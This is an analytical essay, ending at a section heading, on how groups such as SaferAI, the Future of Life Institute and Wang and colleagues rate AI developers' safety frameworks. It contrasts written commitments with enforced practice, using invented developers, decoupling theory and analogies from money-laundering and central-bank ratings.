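# Rating AI developers' safety governance: written commitments and enforced practice

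## Safety frameworks and the organisations that rate them

Several organisations grade the developers of frontier AI models on how well they manage severe risks. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or beat the most advanced ones in existence. The risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, and people losing control of a model. The graders work mostly from what the companies publish. They rely most on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework.

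"Severe" is only roughly defined here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first of these documents, refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and conceded that it was somewhat arbitrary.

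### What a framework contains

A developer starts by listing the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. This step is called risk identification, and each item on the list is a threat model. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common threats in them were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the other threats. Some developers add others, such as harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind) and large-scale unlawful discrimination (Nvidia).

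For each threat, the developer then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the threat becomes serious. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR reproduces, is a model that gives a novice with basic training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Its "Critical" threshold is a model that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. Thresholds describe abilities because a developer can test for an ability before anyone gets hurt. Aviation and nuclear power learned much of their safety practice from accidents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) argues that some AI harms could be too large or too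 permanent to learn from in this way.

Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards, which come in two main families. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief who has the weights has the model. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of it: training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, watching for misuse, restricting access. The whole arrangement is a set of conditional rules. An invented one might read:

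> If the model can guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous pathogen, we will not release it until outside testers have tried for a month to get that help past our filters and failed.

The first half of the rule is the threshold and the second is the safeguard. Stelling and colleagues want both to be measurable, and they want the developer to say beforehand how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Without that figure, an outsider can check that the testers spent their month testing but cannot judge whether a month was enough. They also want the developer to commit to pausing development or deployment if the safeguard cannot reach its standard.

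Decision rights, the last main part of a framework, settle who can approve a release, who can block one, and who can overrule whom. They determine, for example, who may release a model despite a rule against it when a competitor launches a similar one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rival models pose the danger anyway.

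Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including pausing, and leave it unclear who holds a veto. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a recurring set of grades for developers, recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also criticises Google DeepMind for leaving outsiders unable to tell which internal body could halt a deployment against its executives' wishes.

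The twelve frameworks differ in which elements they include. By METR's count in December 2025, all twelve covered deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a firm stopping rule and a heavily hedged one count the same.

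### Where the frameworks came from

The White House had already secured eight looser, voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 21 July 2023. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Two commitments concern product safety. The companies would have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release, and would share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another. Two more concern security. The companies would protect unreleased weights against thieves and insiders, and make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The other four concern public trust. The companies would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limits and suitable uses, give priority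 to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and build systems that help with problems like cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments, and that much of the wording is too vague to establish what would count as compliance. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company behind the field could have kept releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. The September text closed that gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

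None of the eight commitments contained a threshold or a stopping rule. Anthropic introduced both on 19 September 2023 in a policy modelled on an idea from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. The policy set out a series of AI safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at the second level. It committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities outgrew its capacity to comply with the safeguards. Of the higher levels, it had defined only the third in detail. It promised to define the fourth before training any third-level model, and compared the exercise to building an aeroplane in flight.

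OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, the British and South Korean governments made the practice something like an industry norm at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu, signed AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

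The Seoul text also set out what the frameworks should contain. Signatories would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how they would stay below them. They would not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk under the threshold. They would assign responsibility and resources inside the company for meeting these commitments. They would also tell the public how they carried them out, except where disclosure would increase risk, or would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly.

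Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Several signatories had not published one.

Lawmakers who wanted rules for frontier models had no accepted standard for how much risk is too much. But developers had already set out thresholds and procedures in their safety frameworks, and a statute could require them to publish and follow these. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, therefore describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

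### Who rates the developers, and with what

Outsiders began scoring developers' safety policies almost as soon as they were published. Shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in autumn 2023, the British government published 42 practices that it thought frontier developers should follow, and six companies released their safety policies on the same day. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a Cambridge-led group of fifteen researchers, scored the policies against those practices. Each company got two points for a practice that its policy met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure, out of a possible 84. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

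The group reported that no company met more than 82% of best practices, which is slightly generous. A "maybe" earns half marks, so 82% is a share of the points, about 69 of them, and a company could earn 69 points by clearly meeting as few as 27 of the 42 practices. The details are more useful than the totals. Anthropic was the only one of the six companies to have published a threshold-and-safeguard policy. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, but the reviewers suspected that this item was too vague to fail. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, apparently because it misread a question about training data as one about user data, so those lost points are weak evidence of how it handles data.

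A rubric is a set of criteria with described levels of performance, which graders use to assign scores. An indicator is one item on which a rater collects evidence to give or inform a score. Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric of seven criteria, each graded from A to F, with 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete. One criterion is credibility, meaning how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. One indicator of credibility is whether empirical evidence supports the framework's reasoning. Alaga and colleagues offered the rubric for others to use and did not grade any companies themselves.

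Some rubrics use maturity levels, which describe how established a process is. The levels are ordinal, meaning that they are ranked but the distance between them isn't measured. In the handling of safety incidents, for example, staff at the lowest level improvise when something goes wrong. At a higher level, the company has a written procedure and people who know their part in it. At the top level, the company manages the procedure routinely and somebody verifies that it works.

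Four other raters matter for what follows:

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. The edition of July 2026 covers nine companies and 37 indicators.
- SaferAI, the research organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their study, scores the text of the frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.
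- AI Lab Watch has also published scores or ratings, and Stelling and colleagues list it among the earlier evaluations in the field.
- Wang and colleagues, a team from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored the sixteen companies behind the White House commitments.

An indicator can be a yes-or-no question or a collection of evidence. Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company takes steps to protect children, and awarded a point only if the company's own public documents showed that the answer was yes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives the institute's panel a longer evidence sheet on a single indicator. Its entry on Anthropic sets out the company's capability thresholds and notes that the company had not explained how it defined them.

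Raters also draw much of their evidence from system cards, or model cards, which are developers' reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually published at release. A developer writes both its framework, which sets out what it will do with any model that crosses a set threshold, and its system cards, which give its account of what it did with particular models. Anthropic has added a third kind of document, the risk report, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. In each report, it is to assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

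Anthropic's 2023 policy, which included a commitment to pause, helped it earn the top score in the Cambridge-led review. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment, arguing that a developer that paused alone would only hand the lead to less careful rivals. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. In the same edition it again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, which covers dozens of indicators, only a few of which concern the pause pledge. But many people want to use a grade to predict what a developer will do. The month of testing in the invented rule is a small burden on a developer while no rival is close, and a large one once a rival is. It is unclear what a high score indicates about how a developer will act when its rule becomes that burdensome.

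## Written rules, actual practice and results

A score for safety governance can measure any of three things about a developer. The written commitment is what a policy, pledge or law requires the developer to do. Enforced practice is what its staff actually do, including when complying puts the developer at a disadvantage, and what happens when they don't comply. The outcome is the resulting harm or risk, regardless of the rules and practices. Social scientists call measures of written rules de jure and measures of actual conduct de facto.

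A developer's written rules, actual practice and results can differ in quality. A developer can promise thorough tests and then skip them. It can also run every test it promised and still release a model that helps somebody make a weapon, because the tests were poor. A careless developer may cause no harm for years, through luck or because its models are weak.

Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments. They applied 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of twelve developers, and the total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These scores do not measure whether either company follows its framework.

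### The evidence for one rule

Take the rule "we test for dangerous capabilities before release".

A grader can judge the policy as a written commitment from its text alone, without the developer's help, but much depends on the wording. "We will test" is a firmer promise than "we may test". "Release" may or may not cover a preview for a few customers, or use by the developer's own staff. The policy may name the capabilities, the tests and the result that would stop a release, or it may leave these to whoever is in charge at the time.

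To judge a developer's practice, a grader needs records made at the time. For each release, the grader would want the dates of the tests and the release, and the exact version of the model tested, since a developer may go on training a model after the tests. The most informative cases are those where following the rules would set the developer back, such as a launch it postponed because of a bad result, or a waiver and what happened to the manager who granted it. One launch held back in the week that a rival released its own model is better evidence than ten releases that passed easily. System cards contain some of this information, but the developer chooses what to include.

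Evidence about outcomes comes from what happens after release, including reports of misuse, cases where outsiders elicit an ability that the developer's tests missed, and trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help. A record free of catastrophes is only weak evidence that a developer is careful, because catastrophes should be rare even among careless developers. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing one each year and a careless developer has a 1% chance. The careful developer then has a 99.7% chance of going three years without a catastrophe and the careless one has a 97% chance, so three such years do little to distinguish them.

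### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers, Harrow, Pell and Quill, each release ten models over two years. Two of each company's models could guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous pathogen unless somebody notices and fixes the problem. A proper test, in which skilled testers spend four weeks trying to get the model to show this ability, catches such a model nine times in ten.

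Harrow's written policy promises a proper test before every release and allows no waivers. Its staff tested six of the ten models. The other four were due out just after a rival's launch. Managers skipped those tests to save time and faced no consequences.

Pell's entire policy is that it evaluates its models for safety "as appropriate". Its testing team still tested all ten models properly, and the company fixed every problem the team found before release.

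Quill's short, precise rule requires staff to give the model 100 plainly worded requests for help with a pathogen before each release, and the model must refuse every one. Staff ran this test on all ten models and kept signed records. But the test shows only that a model refuses blunt requests. The rule is useless against a determined user, who would break the request into innocent-looking pieces.

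| | Harrow | Pell | Quill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Strongest | Weakest | In between: precise but narrow |
| Releases that complied with the developer's own rule | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10, though the rule is almost impossible to break | 10 of 10 |
| Releases with a proper test | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Dangerous models released, on average | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 |

Rating the written commitments puts Harrow first and Pell last. Rating adherence, meaning how far a developer follows its own commitments, puts Harrow last and gives Quill full marks. Pell comes first only when the rating is based on what the testers did and whether it could have worked. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* accordingly grades a framework's credibility separately from how likely the company is to follow it.

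Harrow's 0.9 assumes that it skips tests at random. Each dangerous model would then have a 40% chance of escaping testing and a further 6% chance of getting through a test undetected, for an expected 0.92 releases across the two models. But Harrow skips tests when a rival has just launched, which may well be when it is hurrying out its most capable models. If both dangerous models are among the four that nobody tested, Harrow releases both, as Quill does, despite having kept its rule 60% of the time. A grader therefore needs to know which models a developer tested as well as how often it complied.

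Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method could underrate a real developer with strong internal practices and sparse documentation, and overrate one with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. They add that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent auditing. They also concede the problem with Quill: a developer could earn good marks for capability thresholds set too high to catch anything, or for hiring auditors who lacked the expertise or independence to find much.

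They argue in their defence that a developer ought to write these practices down, so a low score is a fair comment on the document. That seems right as far as it goes. Nobody outside Pell can hold it to its practices, and no published promise would stop it from adopting a cheaper routine if its head of testing left or money got tight. Harrow's four omissions at least breach its written policy. This is a reason to want Pell to write more down, but not to believe that Harrow's models are safer.

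Rankings of real companies also change depending on what evidence raters use. On framework text alone, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, effectively a tie. They report that AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence such as safety research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework is more explicit about how threats might unfold and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's has more discretionary phrasing. Both raters relied largely on what the companies had published, so neither ranking shows which company tests more carefully.

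### Decoupling

Sociologists call Harrow's and Quill's failures decoupling, a lasting separation between formal policy and practice, or between practice and the result that people expect from it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* to explain why so many organisations had formal structures that didn't seem to run their work. Researchers who went inside organisations kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and kept inspections vague. These findings didn't fit the usual theory that organisations adopt departments, job descriptions and written procedures because these help them coordinate complicated work.

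Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also adopt structures because courts, funders, professional bodies and the public see them as a sign of a properly run organisation. They called the beliefs behind these structures myths because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, resources and some protection against charges of negligence, even if the structure doesn't make it more efficient.

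Conforming to general rules can cause problems when they don't fit the work. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a particular class. Close inspection would record these mismatches, so the organisation keeps its formal structure, lets staff sort out the work informally, and inspects lightly. It also replaces measurable goals with goals it can meet just by operating. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients and try to ignore figures on how many they cure. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies often accept credentials at face value because closer scrutiny would disrupt an arrangement that also suits them.

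They expected organisations in the same industry to have similar written rules but quite different practices, so the resemblance between the twelve published safety frameworks is no evidence that the companies behave alike. They also thought decoupling was most likely where outsiders find the product hard to judge, as in research and development units. An AI developer's customers can quickly see whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. On this theory, we would expect developers to manage a model's usefulness more tightly than its safety.

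Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. They argued that people who believe in the formal structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things work, and they took no position on whether organisations that decouple serve society worse overall. Their paper offers propositions and illustrations, so it gives reasons to look for a gap between written rules and practice but does not estimate how often one exists.

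Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, the familiar kind, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, as with Harrow. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the link between the policy and its goal is weak or unknown, as with Quill. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential as demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies require.

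Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) point out in *Decoupling revisited* that both forms were already present in the 1977 paper, whose list of loose connections includes broken rules as well as decisions that people implement with uncertain consequences. They add that an organisation may fail to implement a policy because it lacks the will, like Harrow, or because it lacks the capacity. A small developer that promises tests nobody on its staff knows how to run would have the same gap as Harrow, but for a more forgivable reason. For means–ends decoupling, Bromley, Hwang and Powell borrow an example from Michael Power's work on auditing. Companies set up audit committees, appoint audit officers and carry out the audits, but all of this may have little to do with the company's core goals.

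Bromley and Powell list three consequences of monitoring activities whose results nobody can see clearly: internal structures grow more complex, the organisation constantly reforms itself, and resources shift away from its core goals. Frequent revision of safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's, which is on its ninth version, could be a sign of constant reform or of a young field learning from its mistakes. The number of versions isn't enough to distinguish the two, so one would have to examine what each revision changed.

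Some theorists object that the two forms of decoupling don't belong together, because Meyer and Rowan were writing about how people come to see an organisation as legitimate, while a gap between means and ends presupposes that somebody can measure what the means achieve. The objection has practical importance for a rater, who can detect policy–practice decoupling by comparing the text with the records, but can detect means–ends decoupling only by knowing what the practice accomplishes, which even perfect records don't show. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) found means–ends decoupling especially in fields where practices, causes and performance are all hard to understand. The paper is about voluntary sustainability standards, where detailed rules help to secure compliance but leave the people who follow them less room to respond to local conditions. Quill's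 100-question rule has a similar weakness, since its rigidity makes it easy to audit but also lets a user get round it.

Studies of charities suggest that a formal document predicts conduct poorly. Bromley and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 from the 7,106 operating charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed their leaders, usually for 90 to 150 minutes. They found that 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. What the leaders called strategic plans varied remarkably, as did how they used them. Some believed fervently in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. All 93 would have received the same mark on a yes-or-no indicator for having a strategic plan.

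Brandtner (2021) compared nonprofits' survey answers about their management with five million words from their websites. Professional staff and regular evaluation kept organisations from embellishing, but mismatches between the two sources remained frequent. Organisations that were subject to ratings also tended to play down their managerial practices in public. Because public text can understate practice as well as overstate it, a rater can't correct for the gap by marking everyone down.

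### Countries with good laws

The largest attempts to measure the gap between written rules and practice have been about governments. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, gives each country it assesses two sets of marks. One set covers technical compliance with 40 recommendations about laws and institutions, each marked compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The other covers effectiveness in achieving 11 results that a working system should produce, each marked high, substantial, moderate or low. A country can therefore score well for making money laundering a crime but badly because it seldom prosecutes anyone for it. Assessors can do much of the technical review from documents, but to judge effectiveness they visit the country, question officials and banks,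 and look at cases and statistics.

In April 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. Countries did much worse on effectiveness. Of 120 countries assessed on anonymous shell companies, 52% had the laws and structures needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9% met the effectiveness requirements. Even the effectiveness ratings don't measure the final outcome, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. They measure something between practice and outcome, and an ambitious rating of AI developers would do roughly the same.

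Economists found a different kind of gap when they compared business regulations with the experience of businesses. *Doing Business*, a yearly World Bank report that has since been discontinued, ranked countries by how friendly their rules were to private enterprise. It covered 189 countries and relied mainly on lawyers, judges and notaries, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015). These experts estimated how much time and money the law required a firm to spend on requirements such as a construction permit. *Doing business in a deals world*, by Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, describes the result as what would happen if officials applied the rules as written. The estimates assume that firms get their permits by the official route and that the state carries out its checks.

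*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compares those estimates with the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, in which firms report their own experience. If practice followed the rules, firms in countries with long legal procedures should have reported long waits. According to Breen and Gillanders' summary of the result, the formal burden of regulation did not correlate with managers' experience of it.

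*Deals versus Rules* (2010), an earlier paper on Africa by Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, found that the *Doing Business* indicators were virtually uncorrelated with firms' reports of their own experience. The gap between law and experience widened as the formal burden grew, because a heavier procedure gave officials and firms more to bargain over. Firms might pay to avoid the official cost of complying. Treatment under the same law varied more among firms within a country than average treatment varied between countries, so a firm could have learned little about its own permit from even a perfect measure of the national average.

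*Doing business in a deals world* reports that stricter rules can even reduce compliance where the state has little capacity to enforce them. Among countries with weak enforcement, extra marks for strictness may therefore go to those with the widest gap between rules and practice.

The clearest case of researchers testing both kinds of measure against an outcome is central bank independence. Governments that want low inflation often make the central bank independent, so that politicians can't order it to print money before an election. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built an index of independence from the statutes of 72 countries over four decades. They also measured independence in practice, using how often the governor changed and a questionnaire that specialists answered for 23 countries. They counted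 turnover because a governor whom politicians can easily remove is likely to do what those politicians want.

In industrial countries, inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence. This was not true in developing countries, but inflation there was higher where central bank governors were replaced more often. The written rule was therefore informative where institutions generally enforced written rules, and elsewhere conduct was more informative. A safety framework that its developer can rewrite looks more like the developing-country case, at least until a court or regulator can enforce it.

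Turnover is also a flawed measure, because a governor who always obeys the finance minister never gets fired and so looks independent. The link with inflation is open to question as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* gives the standard objection that a country that already wants stability may create an independent bank, in which case the law only reflects the preference that keeps prices down. Similarly, if AI developers with strict frameworks turned out to have fewer incidents, the reason might be that cautious people write strict frameworks, in which case a reckless company would gain nothing by copying the text.

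### From countries to developers

Some of these methods and findings apply easily to AI developers. The FATF gives separate marks for rules and for effectiveness, which doesn't require a large sample and would work for a single company. The finding that one law produces very different treatment for different firms also has a close parallel, since a developer applies one framework to many models. It may test a flagship model for weeks but approve a minor update, or a version for internal use, with little testing. A rater with good evidence about one launch should be slow to generalise to the rest.

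The statistical methods used to compare countries work poorly for AI developers. With twelve published frameworks, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, compared with about 0.23 for 72 countries. A moderate relationship between strict texts and careful practice could therefore exist among AI developers without being detectable. The companies are also far from independent cases, since they hire from one another, copy one another's frameworks and respond to the same rivals.

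With so few firms, it makes more sense to study each one closely. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) did this for 17 multinational corporations, using 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a company left its response to local units, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. This difference matters when rating AI developers, because a developer that skips tests through poor coordination needs a different remedy from one that skips them on purpose, and a rater can't tell from a document which it is.

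But interviews require access, and secrecy is the greatest obstacle to copying any of these designs. The World Bank could survey firms about their governments because thousands of managers had applied for permits themselves and had little reason to protect the officials. The people who know whether a developer ran its tests mostly work for the developer, and many can't speak freely. Some of the records are also sensitive for good reasons, since a full account of how a model failed a biological weapons test could help somebody build one. The FATF can overcome secrecy because governments have agreed to let its assessors in, and because a bad report can make it harder for a country's banks to do business abroad. A rater who works from published documents has no such leverage.

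Outcomes are even harder to measure. Cukierman and colleagues could check whether their legal index predicted inflation because statistical offices publish inflation figures every month. No comparable data exist for the catastrophes that safety frameworks address. Researchers can count smaller events, such as cases of misuse or dangerous abilities that a developer's tests missed, but the counts depend on how hard people look. A developer that monitors its users closely will find more misuse than one that doesn't. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that research on corporate social responsibility should move from whether companies carry out their programmes to what the programmes do for the environment and society. Researchers can at least measure a company's emissions, but to estimate how a safety framework changes a one-in-a-thousand risk, they need a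 model of how the harm would come about.

That leaves public evidence of internal conduct, the equivalent of the governor's turnover. For an AI developer, this might include the delay between a model's release and its system card, a launch that slipped after outside testers reported a problem, or the departure of safety leaders. Such evidence is easy to collect, and a company can't easily write it into a policy. It needs to be interpreted as carefully as turnover, because a safety officer who has held the post for five years may have real authority or may never have tried to stop anything.

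## How the main ratings turn evidence into scores

The main ratings of AI developers differ most in how much evidence they use beyond company policy. SaferAI uses none. Wang and colleagues counted what the companies disclosed about their conduct, and the Future of Life Institute gives its panel policies, test results, survey answers and news reports. Every method produces one figure per company, but the figures have no common unit. OpenAI got 33% from SaferAI and 83% from Wang and colleagues, mostly because SaferAI's criteria were much harder to meet.

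### Scoring the text

Stelling and colleagues, the SaferAI team, score frameworks on four dimensions of risk management, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers the known dangers, ways to discover new ones, and analysis of how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it had reached that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks that they keep working. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them, and how much the public learns.

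On each of the 65 criteria under these dimensions, a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, and one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%. A score of 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means that the researchers saw little room for improvement. The steps are closer together at the ends because the team thought it took more precision to distinguish no mention from a passing mention than to separate two middling answers.

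A firm promise scores higher than a hedged one, so a company that writes "we may consider" a measure loses marks even if it always takes that measure. A company can earn full marks on some criteria in either of two ways, for example by evaluating something thoroughly itself or by having outsiders do it.

One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and another did so for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores (one per framework per criterion). The team published the passages and reasoning behind every score, more than 100,000 words in all, so a reader who disputes a score can find the specific sentence they disagree with, which isn't possible with most ratings.

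SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also drew on system cards and research papers. The team dropped these sources for three reasons. A framework is a standing commitment, while a system card records what a company did on one occasion. Large companies publish more, which would give them an advantage. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

The narrower scope makes it harder to infer a company's practice from its score. A 2022 Anthropic paper described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. If a practice like this is missing from the current framework, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it or ran a single experiment and stopped. All twelve frameworks scored between 0% and 10% for finding new kinds of risk, but those scores don't show how much of this work the companies' staff actually do.

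### From one mark to the total

The ratings combine all their scores by weighted average. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 evidence sheet, *Indicator Risk Identification*, gives a simple example using an early version of SaferAI's criteria. Anthropic scored 50% for covering the risks described in the literature and 10% for explaining why it had left some out. The two criteria had equal weight, so Anthropic got 30% for its handling of known risks.

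One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria covers risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. To satisfy it, a framework must explicitly state a tolerance for each kind of danger. This could be a number of deaths for biological weapons, a sum of money for cyberattacks, or a described scenario. A promise to avoid "severe" harm would score low, because two readers could disagree about whether the company had broken it.

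The companion sheet on risk analysis, also from the Future of Life Institute, gives July 2025 scores on almost the same criterion. OpenAI got 50% on it, 10% for expressing the tolerance at least partly in numbers, and 0% for expressing it wholly in numbers. These three criteria had equal weight, so OpenAI's average for defining a tolerance was 20%.

That average made up 80% of a larger item, setting a risk tolerance. The other 20% was for having a proper process for choosing the tolerance, where OpenAI scored nothing, so its mark for the whole item was 16%. The item in turn made up 35% of the risk analysis dimension, which was a quarter of the total. The share of the total that depended on the original criterion was therefore:

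1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023

A perfect score on this criterion was worth about 2.3 percentage points of the overall score, and OpenAI's 50% earned it about 1.2. Most companies could gain those points by adding a paragraph to their framework, but the score can't measure whether that paragraph would change any decision about a model.

xAI did far better than its rivals on this item in July 2025. It scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance, compared with 24% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI, 7% for Anthropic and 3% for Google DeepMind. In SaferAI's later study no company reached 25%. One possible reason is that xAI changed its document. Its framework was still a draft in July, and Stelling and colleagues report that the final version, published in August, removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. The criterion had also become stricter, since it now required a tolerance for all risks and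 not just most of them. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

### The twelve scores and the peer ceiling

Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came within a point of Anthropic, and G42 was third with 24%, just ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. These scores are low against a deliberately aspirational benchmark, which describes what a mature high-risk industry would do. Those industries had decades to develop these practices.

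Stelling and colleagues therefore added a benchmark based on the companies' own results, called the peer ceiling. They took the highest score that any of the twelve frameworks achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the usual weights. Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, are scored on two equally weighted criteria, safeguards and audits. Ash gets 90% and 10% respectively, for an average of 50%. Birch gets 10% and 75%, for an average of 42.5%. The peer ceiling averages Ash's 90% and Birch's 75% to give 82.5%, which is higher than either company's own score.

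The ceiling for the real frameworks was 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. A company could copy many of the missing practices from a competitor within months. For instance, only Anthropic documented something like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

In risk analysis, by contrast, a framework combining the best passages from all twelve would have scored only 28%, the same as OpenAI's own score to the nearest point. The industry seems not to have worked out how to do risk analysis, at least on paper, so lower-scoring developers would gain little by copying the leaders.

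Stelling and colleagues treat the ceiling as evidence that higher scores are feasible. This is reasonable for the documents, since somebody has already written each passage, but the ceiling is weaker evidence about practice. A passage shows that one company was willing to make a promise, but not that the company could keep it, and nobody has tried to follow all the best practices at once.

SaferAI helped G42, which ranks third, write its framework, as the study discloses in a footnote. Even without favouritism, this could have raised G42's score, because people who have thought hard about what a good framework contains will tend to help write one that does well by their own criteria. G42's lead over Meta and Google DeepMind comes entirely from governance, where it scored 38%, second only to Anthropic. On the average of the other three dimensions, it would have come fifth. Until somebody outside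 SaferAI has used the published reasoning to check the governance scores, it seems wise not to make much of G42's rank.

All of these figures are also getting old. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The study is still the best account of the method, but its ranking applies to an earlier set of documents.

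### Counting what companies disclose

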